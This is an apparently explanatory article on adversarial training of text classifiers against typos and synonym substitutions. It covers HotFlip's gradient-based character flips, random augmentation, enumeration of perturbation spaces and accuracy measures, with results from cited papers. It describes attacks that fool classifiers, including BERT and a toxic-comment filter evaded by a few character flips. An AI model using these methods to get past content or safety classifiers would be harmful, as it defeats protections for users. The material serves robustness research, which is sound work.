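# Adversarial training of text classifiers against word substitutions and typos: random augmentation, HotFlip and curriculum methods

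## The training problem when an attacker may change words or characters

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as a topic for a news item or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They can be accurate on new texts and still fail after a trivial edit. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a normally trained network that correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) reports a network that switched from negative to positive on "you've seen them a million times" when a typo turned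 "seen" into "sern".

Researchers call such altered texts adversarial examples, and they call a procedure that searches for them an attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into three main families: training on altered texts, detecting or controlling the alterations, and proving that no allowed alteration can succeed. Most published work belongs to the first family, called adversarial training. The third family overlaps with the first because training can also try to reduce a quantity computed by a proof technique.

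### Vectors, loss and gradient

A neural text classifier first converts each text into a sequence of vectors. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) uses an alphabet of 70 characters and represents each character as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A word-level classifier looks up each word in a table of vectors, each often 300 numbers long, where words with similar uses tend to have nearby vectors. Both kinds of classifier have a finite list of symbols, so a point halfway between the vectors for "film" and "movie" usually doesn't correspond to any word.

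The network computes a score for each label from these vectors and turns the scores into probabilities. The loss, written L(x, y, θ), measures how badly the network does on a text x whose correct label is y, where θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. With two labels, a loss above 0.69 means the network chose the wrong one.

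The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each number that can vary. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the parameters and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation for the input vectors shows which parts of the text affect the loss most, and the HotFlip attack uses this to pick a damaging character or word.

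### The perturbation space and the budget

The perturbation space R(x) contains the original text x and every altered version of it that the attacker may produce and that should keep the same label. The budget δ is the largest number of changes of a given kind that the attacker may make to one text. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) specifies a space as a list of pairs, each consisting of a kind of change (delete a stop word such as "the", substitute a synonym, swap two adjacent characters) and its budget. Changes may not overlap, so a word that has been changed once cannot be changed again.

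Take the sentence "The film was very funny". Suppose the attacker may replace "film" with "movie" and "funny" with "amusing", and may mistype "very" as "vrey". With a budget of two synonyms and one typo, the space holds eight texts:

- The film was very funny
- The movie was very funny
- The film was very amusing
- The movie was very amusing
- The film was vrey funny
- The movie was vrey funny
- The film was vrey amusing
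- The movie was vrey amusing

Allowing at most one synonym substitution would remove the two texts that contain both "movie" and "amusing", leaving six. Without that limit, adding a second synonym for each of the two words would raise the count from eight to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

Longer texts give the attacker more places to change. If n places have one alternative each and the attacker may change up to δ of them, the number of possible texts, including the original, is 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, δ), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of n. The "million times" sentence has 26 letters, and Huang and colleagues allowed one neighbouring key for each. There are therefore 26 texts with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 altered versions of a six-word sentence at δ = 3. For the sentence with the most variants in their film-review test set, the count rose from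 206 at δ = 1 to 21,116 at δ = 2 and 1,436,026 at δ = 3.

Jia and colleagues let an attacker change any number of words in a text at once, so the number of possible variants is the product of the number of choices at each position. The median film review in their data had 10^31 variants, and the one with the most had 10^271.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unaltered texts small. Adversarial training puts the worst text in the perturbation space in place of the original:

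min over θ of E[ max over z in R(x) of L(z, y, θ) ]

Here E is the average over texts x and their labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the worst-case loss, and searching for the text that attains it is called the inner maximisation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took this objective from the much older literature on robust optimisation and made it central to training robust image classifiers. They valued the guarantee it gives. If the worst-case loss on a film review is below 0.69, the classifier gets every text in that review's space right, whatever attack someone later invents.

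In the image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, each pixel could vary continuously within a small range, so an attack could increase the loss in small steps along the gradient. They repeated this from many random starting points and reached similar losses, which they took as evidence that gradient methods would rarely find a much higher one. Words and characters cannot be changed in such small steps, but a text has only finitely many variants, so in principle a computer can find the exact maximum loss by running the network on all of them.

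This search takes too much computation to use in training. The Stanford film-review collection has 67,349 training sentences. If each had as many variants as the "million times" sentence, one pass through the data would take about 199 million runs of the network instead of 67,349. The results would also soon be out of date, because every update of θ can change which variant is worst. For a review with 10^31 variants, nobody could finish even one search.

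Practical methods therefore approximate the worst-case loss from below or from above. Methods that approximate it from below try some of the texts in R(x) and keep the highest loss they find, which can't exceed the true maximum. Random augmentation and HotFlip both work this way. Methods that approximate it from above enclose all of R(x) in a larger region that is easy to compute with, and bound the loss over that region. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) illustrates this with one-number word vectors, 0.1 for "movie" and 0.15 for "film". The interval from 0.1 to 0.15 covers both words and every number in between, and interval bound propagation carries such intervals through the network layer by layer. A3T, the method in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, searches over some kinds of change and bounds the others.

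Of the two approximations, a search can underestimate the worst-case loss and an interval bound can overestimate it. Suppose that the classifier gets the worst of the eight variants above wrong, giving the correct label a probability of 0.40, a loss of 0.92. A search that tries three other variants might find nothing worse than 0.60, a loss of 0.51, and the training step would then use a text that the classifier already gets right. Now suppose that the worst variant gets 0.70, so the classifier is right on all eight. An interval bound might still guarantee a probability of only 0.30, a loss of 1.20, and training would keep adjusting the classifier for inputs that no attacker could type.

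### Four measures of accuracy

Testing runs into the same obstacle as training, and the literature uses four measures that deal with it differently.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier gets right.
- **Attack accuracy** is the share it still gets right after a named attack has done its search.
- **Exhaustive accuracy** is the share it gets right under every perturbation in the space, found by trying them all. Huang and colleagues call this "oracle" accuracy.
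- **Certified accuracy** is the share for which a bound proves that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer.

Five imaginary test texts are enough to pull the four apart:

| Text | What happens | Clean | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every variant is right, and the bound proves it | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | Every variant is right, but the bound is too loose to prove it | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
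| C | One variant is wrong, but the attack misses it | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| D | The attack finds a wrong variant | ✓ | – | – | – |
| E | The original is already wrong | – | – | – | – |
| Share correct | | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

When all three are measured over the same perturbation space, certified accuracy is at most exhaustive accuracy, which is at most attack accuracy. A valid proof covers every variant of a text, so a certified text also passes the exhaustive test. A text that passes the exhaustive test has no misclassified variant for an attack to find. An attack that uses words from outside the space can push attack accuracy below exhaustive accuracy.

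The gaps can be large. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports all four figures for an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, when the attacker may delete up to two stop words and substitute up to two synonyms. After ordinary training on film-review sentences, clean accuracy was 84.6%, accuracy under HotFlip 71.9%, exhaustive accuracy 68.9% and certified accuracy 4.6%. Certified accuracy is a poor guide here to how often the network fails, because the bound was too loose to prove robustness on most of the sentences that passed the exhaustive test.

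When a text has too many possible altered versions to check them all, researchers can measure only accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. The accuracy that an exhaustive check would find lies between the two. Jia and colleagues used random augmentation to train a convolutional network, which scans a text through a short sliding window, on long film reviews. It scored 35.2% under their attack and 0.3% by certification. The experiment does not show whether a stronger attack would have greatly lowered the first figure or a tighter bound would have raised the second.

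### The three datasets

Most of the experiments use one or more of three public collections. AG News has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, divided equally among world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Each item consists of the title and description of a news article, according to *An Innovative Word Encoding Method For Text Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019). The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, contains sentences from film reviews. It originally had five grades of sentiment, but the experiments mostly use the two-label version, also called SST2, which has 67,349 training, 872 validation and 1,821 test examples. IMDB also contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, but it uses whole reviews, which can be hundreds of words long.

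Which measures can be computed depends largely on text length. For character typos, Huang and colleagues could enumerate every variant of the SST sentences up to δ = 3, but they could do so for AG News items only up to δ = 2, where one item had 260,282 variants. On IMDB, exhaustive accuracy is infeasible to compute when every word is open to substitution.

### When a change alters the label

Training on an altered text reuses the original's label, as does every accuracy measure above except clean accuracy. This assumes that no change in R(x) alters the correct label, but a single synonym can alter it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

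For topic and sentiment, the danger comes more from words that are not synonyms in their context. Morris and colleagues show an attack that turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success, though a human reader might well have judged the new version negative too. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, trace part of the problem to dictionaries that list synonyms for every sense of a word. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". They found that only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements one dictionary-based attack had made in AG News items matched the sense of the original word.

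A series of near-synonym substitutions can also reverse a word's meaning. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by a chain of near-synonyms as the same word, and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would fall into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow only one substitution per position, chosen from the near-synonyms of the original word. Typos can change the meaning too, though the risk is smaller. For example, a slip that turns "your" into "tour" produces a real word, and the reader has to work out the intended one from context.

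Word substitutions can change the label a human reader would give a text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews, some of them altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Participants chose the original label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so about 17 percentage points of the disagreement can be attributed to the attacks. Agreement with the original label varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4%, close to guessing, for two attacks that take replacements from a language model, and 84.2%, not significantly different from the unaltered reviews, for the attack drawn from Jia and colleagues' paper.

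These were all successful attacks, and a swap that changes a classifier's answer is probably more likely than an average swap to change a reader's. In a smaller test in *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators kept the same sentiment after a synonym swap in 85% of original texts, but in only 71% of texts that an attack had constructed so that the swap would flip the model's prediction. The survey figures are therefore a poor guide to how much of a whole perturbation space is mislabelled. They are more relevant to attack and exhaustive accuracy, where one mislabelled variant is enough to count a text as a failure, even if the classifier's answer is correct for that variant.

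## HotFlip: choosing the damaging change from the gradient

HotFlip is an attack that estimates the effect of every possible character change from a single gradient calculation. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced it for classifiers that read text one character at a time, then trained a classifier on the texts it produced. It is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the answers.

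Changing one character is often enough to change the predicted label. The classifier in the HotFlip paper labeled a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as "world" with a probability of 57%. When "mood" became "mooP", it labeled the item "science and technology" with a probability of 95%.

### From the gradient to a flip score

A flip replaces the character at one position with another. In the vector of 0s and a single 1 that stands for the character, flipping a to b subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. Call this change v. If the loss rose or fell along a straight line, its new value would be

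L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · v

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss for the input. Only two entries of v differ from zero, so the product reduces to a subtraction:

score(i, a → b) = g(i, b) − g(i, a)

Here g(i, c) is the gradient entry for character c at position i. A forward pass runs the network on the text and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes all the gradient entries at once, including those for characters the text doesn't contain. HotFlip picks the flip with the highest score.

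Suppose a classifier decides whether a headline is about sport, and the headline contains the word "win". With an alphabet of five letters, the gradient entries for that word might look like this (the numbers are invented), with the flip scores in brackets:

| Position | Present letter | i | n | p | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | 0.0 (0.4) | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.5) | −0.4 | 0.5 (0.9) |
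| 2 | i | −0.2 | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.4) |
| 3 | n | 0.2 (−0.4) | 0.6 | 0.9 (0.3) | 0.1 (−0.5) | 0.7 (0.1) |

The largest gradient entry is 0.9, for "p" in the third position. But the "n" already there has an entry of 0.6, so replacing it with "p" scores only 0.3. The best flip changes "w" to "x" in the first position, which scores 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 and produces "xin".

### When the estimate picks the wrong flip

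The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original text, but a flip moves a full step away from that text, and the slope can change over that step.

Suppose the original loss is 0.20, and someone runs the network on the three texts with the highest scores:

| New word | Score | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xin | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 58% |
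| nin | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 27% |
| wpn | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |

HotFlip would choose "xin", which the classifier still gets right, and would miss "nin", which it gets wrong.

In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, three of HotFlip's inventors, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), measured how far the estimate can be trusted. They made the best-scoring flip in every word of each German test sentence and compared the summed scores with the true rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical orderings. However, this comparison ranks whole sentences, while an attacker needs to rank the candidate flips within one text. Sentence length may also account for part of the correlation, because long sentences have more words to flip and more words to mistranslate.

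Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, studied how well the gradient ranks individual token replacements in attacks on search systems, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The gradient ranked the truly best replacement first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size they use as an example, a random ranking would place it in the top ten about 0.03% of the time.

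*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports a less favourable check of the gradient estimates, made during a search for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, the higher-ranked ones were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than the lower-ranked ones. But their improvements were larger, so the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Both results suggest using the gradient to draw up a shortlist, then running the network on each candidate before choosing.

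### Insertions, deletions and several changes

The same formula covers insertions and deletions if each word occupies a fixed number of slots, with blanks after its last letter. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" takes two flips: the fourth slot changes from "t" to "!", and the fifth from a blank to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" to make "hips" takes five flips, because every later letter moves one slot to the left and the last slot becomes blank. The score of an insertion or deletion is the sum of its flip scores.

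A long chain adds up more terms than a short one, so its score would tend to be more extreme. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the length of the change vector, √(2N) for N flips, which is 2 for "pas!t" and about 3.16 for "hips". In their later translation experiments, this kind of scaling made little difference. The attack on news items used simple flips about 80% of the time and chose deletions twice as often as insertions.

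Most texts need more than one change. A greedy search makes the best-scoring change, computes the gradient again on the new text, and repeats. This can lead to a dead end if the best first change leaves nothing useful to do next. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step. With a beam of width b, it computes the gradient for each of the b texts, scores all their possible next changes, and keeps the b sequences with the highest totals. A sequence of three changes has the total

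(score of change 1 on x₀) + (score of change 2 on x₁) + (score of change 3 on x₂)

where x₀ is the original and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes. The errors in the estimates therefore accumulate along the sequence. The translation version corrects this at almost no cost. The forward pass on each kept text already gives its true loss, so the search uses true losses for the changes made so far and an estimate only for the next one.

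The main AG News attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of a text's characters. With these settings, it could fool the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to give a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text.

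Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, compared several searches on a classifier for toxic comments. They counted how many flips each search needed before the classifier stopped calling a toxic comment toxic. About 15% of the comments mostly repeated the same profanities, so they also gave averages for the other 85%. The times below are their figures divided by the time for greedy search:

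| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, the 85% | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| Gradient shortlist with exact losses, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

On the ordinary comments, choosing flips by gradient required less than a tenth as many as choosing them at random. Widening the beam made almost no further difference there and helped mainly on comments with repeated profanities. Checking a shortlist with exact losses reduced the number of flips further on both sets, which suggests that errors in the gradient estimate were causing extra flips even where one or two would have been enough.

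### What the search costs

An exact search for the best single flip in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet must try 69 replacements at each position, which takes 200 × 69 = 13,800 forward passes. HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and a search for the largest of the 13,800 scores. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so HotFlip reduces network computation more than a thousandfold.

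For a budget of r changes and a beam of width b, HotFlip needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search needs O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the number of characters in the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With r = 20 and b = 10, HotFlip needs about 200 passes of each kind, and the exact search needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

The gradient attack's advantage over a random attack is smaller when measured in time. In the German translation experiments, an attack that tried to remove a chosen word from the output changed 1.9 characters on average when it followed the gradient and 6.5 when it chose at random. The gradient version ran the model about 1,900 times, compared with 7,800 for the random one. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the running times comparable because the gradient attack also does backward passes and sorts the results.

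### Training on HotFlip's texts

Even 200 forward and backward passes per text are too many to repeat throughout training. The training version in the 2017 paper therefore simplifies the attack. It uses only flips, since insertions and deletions take longer to generate by a factor equal to the maximum word length. It also computes the gradient only once, on the original text, and applies all the highest-scoring flips together. Tuning on held-out data led to a budget of 20% of the characters, or 40 flips in a text of 200. In outline, each training step does the following:

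1. Run the current network forward and backward on a batch of texts.
2. Score every flip and apply the best 20% of the text's length at once.
3. Add the altered texts to the batch, with their original labels.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on both the original and altered texts.

This is online augmentation, which generates new altered texts against the current network during training. For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the procedure again by making the best change in each word separately, which avoids sorting scores across the whole text. Training with this procedure took three times as long as usual. They also had to train on the unaltered texts to keep translations of clean input good.

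The AG News experiment used a network that combines convolutions over characters with an LSTM. The researchers compared HotFlip training with ordinary training and two other defences. One trained on randomly generated black-box flips. The other added noise to the character vectors, adapting a method that *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) had developed for word vectors. This method computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the vectors in a text and adds ε · g / ‖g‖, a step of fixed length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because the resulting vectors match no real word, Miyato and colleagues intended the method only to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, not to defend against an attacker.

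The test attack used flips only, chosen by beam search. The first two columns of figures come from Ebrahimi and colleagues. The last converts them to attack accuracy, assuming that they counted success only over texts the classifier had first got right:

| Training | Clean error | Attack success | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Noise on character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
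| Random black-box flips | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

HotFlip training gave the best result in both original columns. Its clean error was 0.62 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training, a difference of about 47 of the 7,600 test items. The table has one figure for each method and no measure of variation between training runs, so this difference is weak evidence that HotFlip training improves accuracy on clean text. The fall of almost 29 points in attack success is much less likely to be due to chance.

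Random flips did little because few of them raise the loss much, so most of the training texts they produce are ones the classifier would have got right anyway. Miyato and colleagues explain that random noise is similarly weak because, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and a step along it barely changes the loss.

### Why the attack still succeeds on 69% of texts

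Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the high remaining success rate mainly to the difference between the two attackers. The test attacker uses beam search and computes new gradients after each change, while the training attacker computes them once. The training attacker can change more characters, 20% against the 10% stated for the test attack, but this doesn't make up for the difference.

In the "win" example, flipping "w" to "x" scores 0.9 on the original text and flipping "i" to "p" scores 0.6, so the training attacker might make both flips for an estimated loss increase of 1.5. But once "win" has become "xin", the classifier may no longer recognise the word, in which case the second flip would add nothing to the loss. The test attacker would detect this from a new gradient and move on to a different word. It would also find flips that looked harmless in the original text but became damaging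 after the first change.

Training therefore lowers the loss on one altered version of each text, but the loss on other versions in the perturbation space can stay high. The 2017 experiment fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't train a classifier against the full beam search for comparison. The 69% figure also doesn't measure how many texts have a damaging variant that beam search missed. Later researchers measured this by trying every possible change.

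Their translation experiments used the same attack for training and testing, which made one change per word, chosen from a single gradient. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. For German, an ordinarily trained model scored 31.81 on clean text and 5.50 under attack. A model trained against the attack had the same clean score but scored 26.51 under attack. Training on random changes of the same kinds gave only 10.79 under the gradient attack. The model trained on gradient-chosen changes scored only 7.75 on words with their letters thoroughly scrambled, so its robustness depended heavily on the test resembling the training.

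Training against the same attack used in testing also helped a more modern classifier. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on film-review sentences. Their attack, Charmer, puts a space at each position in turn to find where the loss is most sensitive, then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions. It doesn't use gradients. With one character change allowed in both training and testing, Charmer's success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%, and the success rate of a word-substitution attack stayed at 95%. The 20% can't be compared directly with HotFlip's 69% because the tasks and budgets differ too much.

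The attack used in training doesn't always have to be as thorough as the one used in testing. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tested it on AG News items with one character changed. Their faster attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there. Training with it gave 59.8% accuracy under attack, against 60.2% for training with the full Charmer search, and it took 3.2 seconds rather than 118 to attack a batch of 128 texts. In a larger CLIP model, training with entirely random changes raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the faster search.

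A training attacker that makes only one change doesn't have to account for interactions between changes. HotFlip's training attacker makes dozens of changes at once and ignores how they interact, which may be why its shortcut left a much larger gap.

### Do readers still see the original label?

The attack would mean little if its typos also confused people. To reduce the risk that a typo changes the meaning, HotFlip allows a character change only when the new word is absent from the vocabulary, so it could not turn "mood" into "moon". Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 600 news items that the classifier had originally labeled correctly. Half were altered versions that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

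Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip and found that its changes to toxic comments had a similarly small effect on annotators' judgments. Annotators called 89.8% of the original comments toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones.

Both checks covered attacks that stop as soon as the classifier fails, usually after a few changes. HotFlip training uses texts with a fifth of their characters replaced, or about one character per five-letter word. Neither study tested whether people can still label these texts correctly.

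### Flipping whole words

The character version of HotFlip needs a gradient entry for every character, so it works only on character-level models, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out. A word-level model has one entry per word, and the same subtraction estimates the effect of replacing one word with another. But the replacement can change the sentence's meaning. The flip that most raises the loss on "this was a good movie" may well be from "good" to "bad", which should change the classifier's answer.

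To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed four constraints:

- The cosine similarity between the two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, must exceed 0.8.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The original word may not be a stop word, such as "the".
- The replacement may not be another form of the same word.

They applied this version to a convolutional network trained on SST. One successful attack changed "intriguing" to "interesting", and another changed "good" to "terrific" in a sentence that mocked a film by praising only its name. With one or two flips, the attack found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly.

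Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples are a smaller threat to word-level models. They suggest that character-level models are more brittle because they build a vector for any string, including misspellings. For instance, changing "local" to "loral" moved the vector close to those for "moral" and "coral". A word-level model would treat "loral" as an unknown word.

The 2% figure depends as much on the constraints as on the network, though. The constraints leave few replacements for most words, and the attack could change at most two words. Under the attack by Jia and colleagues, which had no limit on the number of substitutions, even a network trained with random augmentation misclassified most long film reviews. The constraints also don't guarantee that a replacement preserves the meaning. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the word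 vectors of their baseline model, because both words occur in the same kinds of sentence. The two words are also the same part of speech, so only the similarity threshold could stop the attack from swapping them.

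## Random augmentation and HotFlip tested against every possible change

A HotFlip attack can fail to fool a classifier even when some allowed change would. Huang and colleagues kept their perturbation spaces small enough to run the network on every variant, so they could check whether any such change existed. They used this exhaustive test to compare ordinary training, random augmentation and HotFlip training.

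The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of SST sentences from their characters, classifying it from their words, and classifying the topic of AG News items from their characters. All the networks were shallow convolutional networks with 100 filters, which were five characters or words wide for SST and ten characters wide for AG News. Each network averaged every filter's output across the text. The SST networks computed label scores directly from these averages, while the AG News networks used two more small layers.

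Attacks on a character-level network could replace any letter with one fixed neighbour on an American keyboard. Attacks on the word-level network could replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech from PPDB, a database of paraphrases. The budget was δ = 3 for all training and for the SST tests, but δ = 2 for the AG News tests. At these test budgets, an SST input had at most 5,136 synonym variants, while typos produced up to 260,282 variants of an input in AG News and 1,436,026 in SST.

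### Training on an average

Random augmentation takes four steps for each training text:

1. Draw one variant at random from the perturbation space, within the budget.
2. Compute the loss on the original text and on the variant, using the original's label for both.
3. Add the two losses with a weight of 0.5 each.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the sum.

HotFlip training in this experiment differed only in the first step, which used the variant that HotFlip picked against the current network, again with a weight of 0.5.

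If every variant is equally likely to be drawn, random augmentation minimises

E[ ½ L(x, y, θ) + ½ · (average of L(z, y, θ) over all z in R(x)) ]

The average loss over a text's variants can be much lower than the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over those variants. Suppose a text has 21,116 variants, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on all but five of them and 0.05 on those five. The average loss is 0.0520 and the worst-case loss is 3.00. Raising the probability on those five to 0.95 would lower the average only to 0.0513, so training on the average barely rewards correcting them.

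In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) describe average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative. They propose training models to be robust to most perturbations rather than all, and test this approach on image classifiers.

### The chance of drawing a damaging variant

A network can learn from a damaging variant only if training happens to draw it. With five such variants among 21,116 and one draw in each of 20 passes through the data, the chance of drawing at least one is

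1 − (1 − 5/21,116)²⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A 50% chance would take about 2,900 passes. A successful draw produces only one update at half weight, which later updates may undo. Jia and colleagues used an offline version that adds K random variants of each text to the training set, so more passes repeat the same variants without covering new ones.

The figure of five is only an illustration, and the true number depends on how many typos it takes to fool the network. The SST sentence with 1,436,026 variants has 205 letters that the attacker can change. If one particular typo fools the network whatever else changes, every variant containing that typo is damaging. The chances for 20 draws at δ = 3 are then:

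| What fools the network | Damaging variants | Share of the space | Chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular typo | 20,911 | 1.5% | 25% |
| Two particular typos together | 204 | 0.014% | 0.3% |
| Three particular typos together | 1 | 0.00007% | 0.001% |

Random augmentation therefore has a reasonable chance of exposing single damaging typos, but almost none of exposing damaging combinations.

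This arithmetic treats each text separately, so it understates the benefit of random augmentation. The network applies the same filters to every text, so training on a misspelling of "terrible" in one review can help it handle the word in another. Twenty passes through the SST training set would produce about 1.3 million altered texts, with common words misspelled in many ways.

### How rare damaging substitutions are

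*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that most long IMDB reviews had a variant that BERT misclassified, but that few random variants had this effect. An attacker could replace up to a quarter of a review's words, choosing from at most five synonyms for each. A search for misclassified variants succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and changed 4.5 words on average. The researchers then drew 5,000 random variants of each of 1,000 reviews. For 90.66% of these reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of the variants correctly.

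These results support the idea that a random draw is a poor way to find the worst case, but they can't confirm a share as small as five in 21,116. The sample size keeps the error for each review within 2.5 percentage points with 99.5% probability, which is too coarse to distinguish one damaging variant in 100 from one in 10,000. Such differences are decisive for training, because 20 draws will include at least one damaging variant 88% of the time if 10% of variants are damaging, but only 2% of the time if 0.1% are.

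Damaging changes are more common when the replacement doesn't have to preserve the meaning. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tried every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 at every position in AG News items, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor. They counted a word as flipping an item if it changed the classifier's answer in at least one position. By this measure, 95% of the words flipped at least 6.5% of the items, and about 9% of all word-item pairs produced a flip.

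The share of individual substitutions that work must be lower than 9%, because a pairing counts if the substitution works at even one position. With 43 words in an average item, the share could be as low as about 0.2%. Many of the replacements would also change what the item is about, so a network that changes its answer is not necessarily wrong.

### What enumeration found

The table shows the results for the three kinds of training. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of texts on which HotFlip found a failure, out of those that the network classified correctly when unaltered but got wrong in at least one variant.

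| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exhaustive accuracy | Vulnerable texts HotFlip exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| | Random | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 64% |
| | HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| SST words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| | Random | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 92% |
| | HotFlip | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |
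| AG News characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| | Random | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 66% |
| | HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |

HotFlip training had the highest exhaustive accuracy of the three on every task. But on SST characters, accuracy under HotFlip greatly exaggerates the benefit. It rose by 38.4 points compared with ordinary training, while exhaustive accuracy rose by only 15.5. For almost half of the test sentences, about 890 of 1,821, the network was correct under HotFlip but misclassified another variant. Training the same kind of network on interval bounds gave a much higher exhaustive accuracy of 73.1%.

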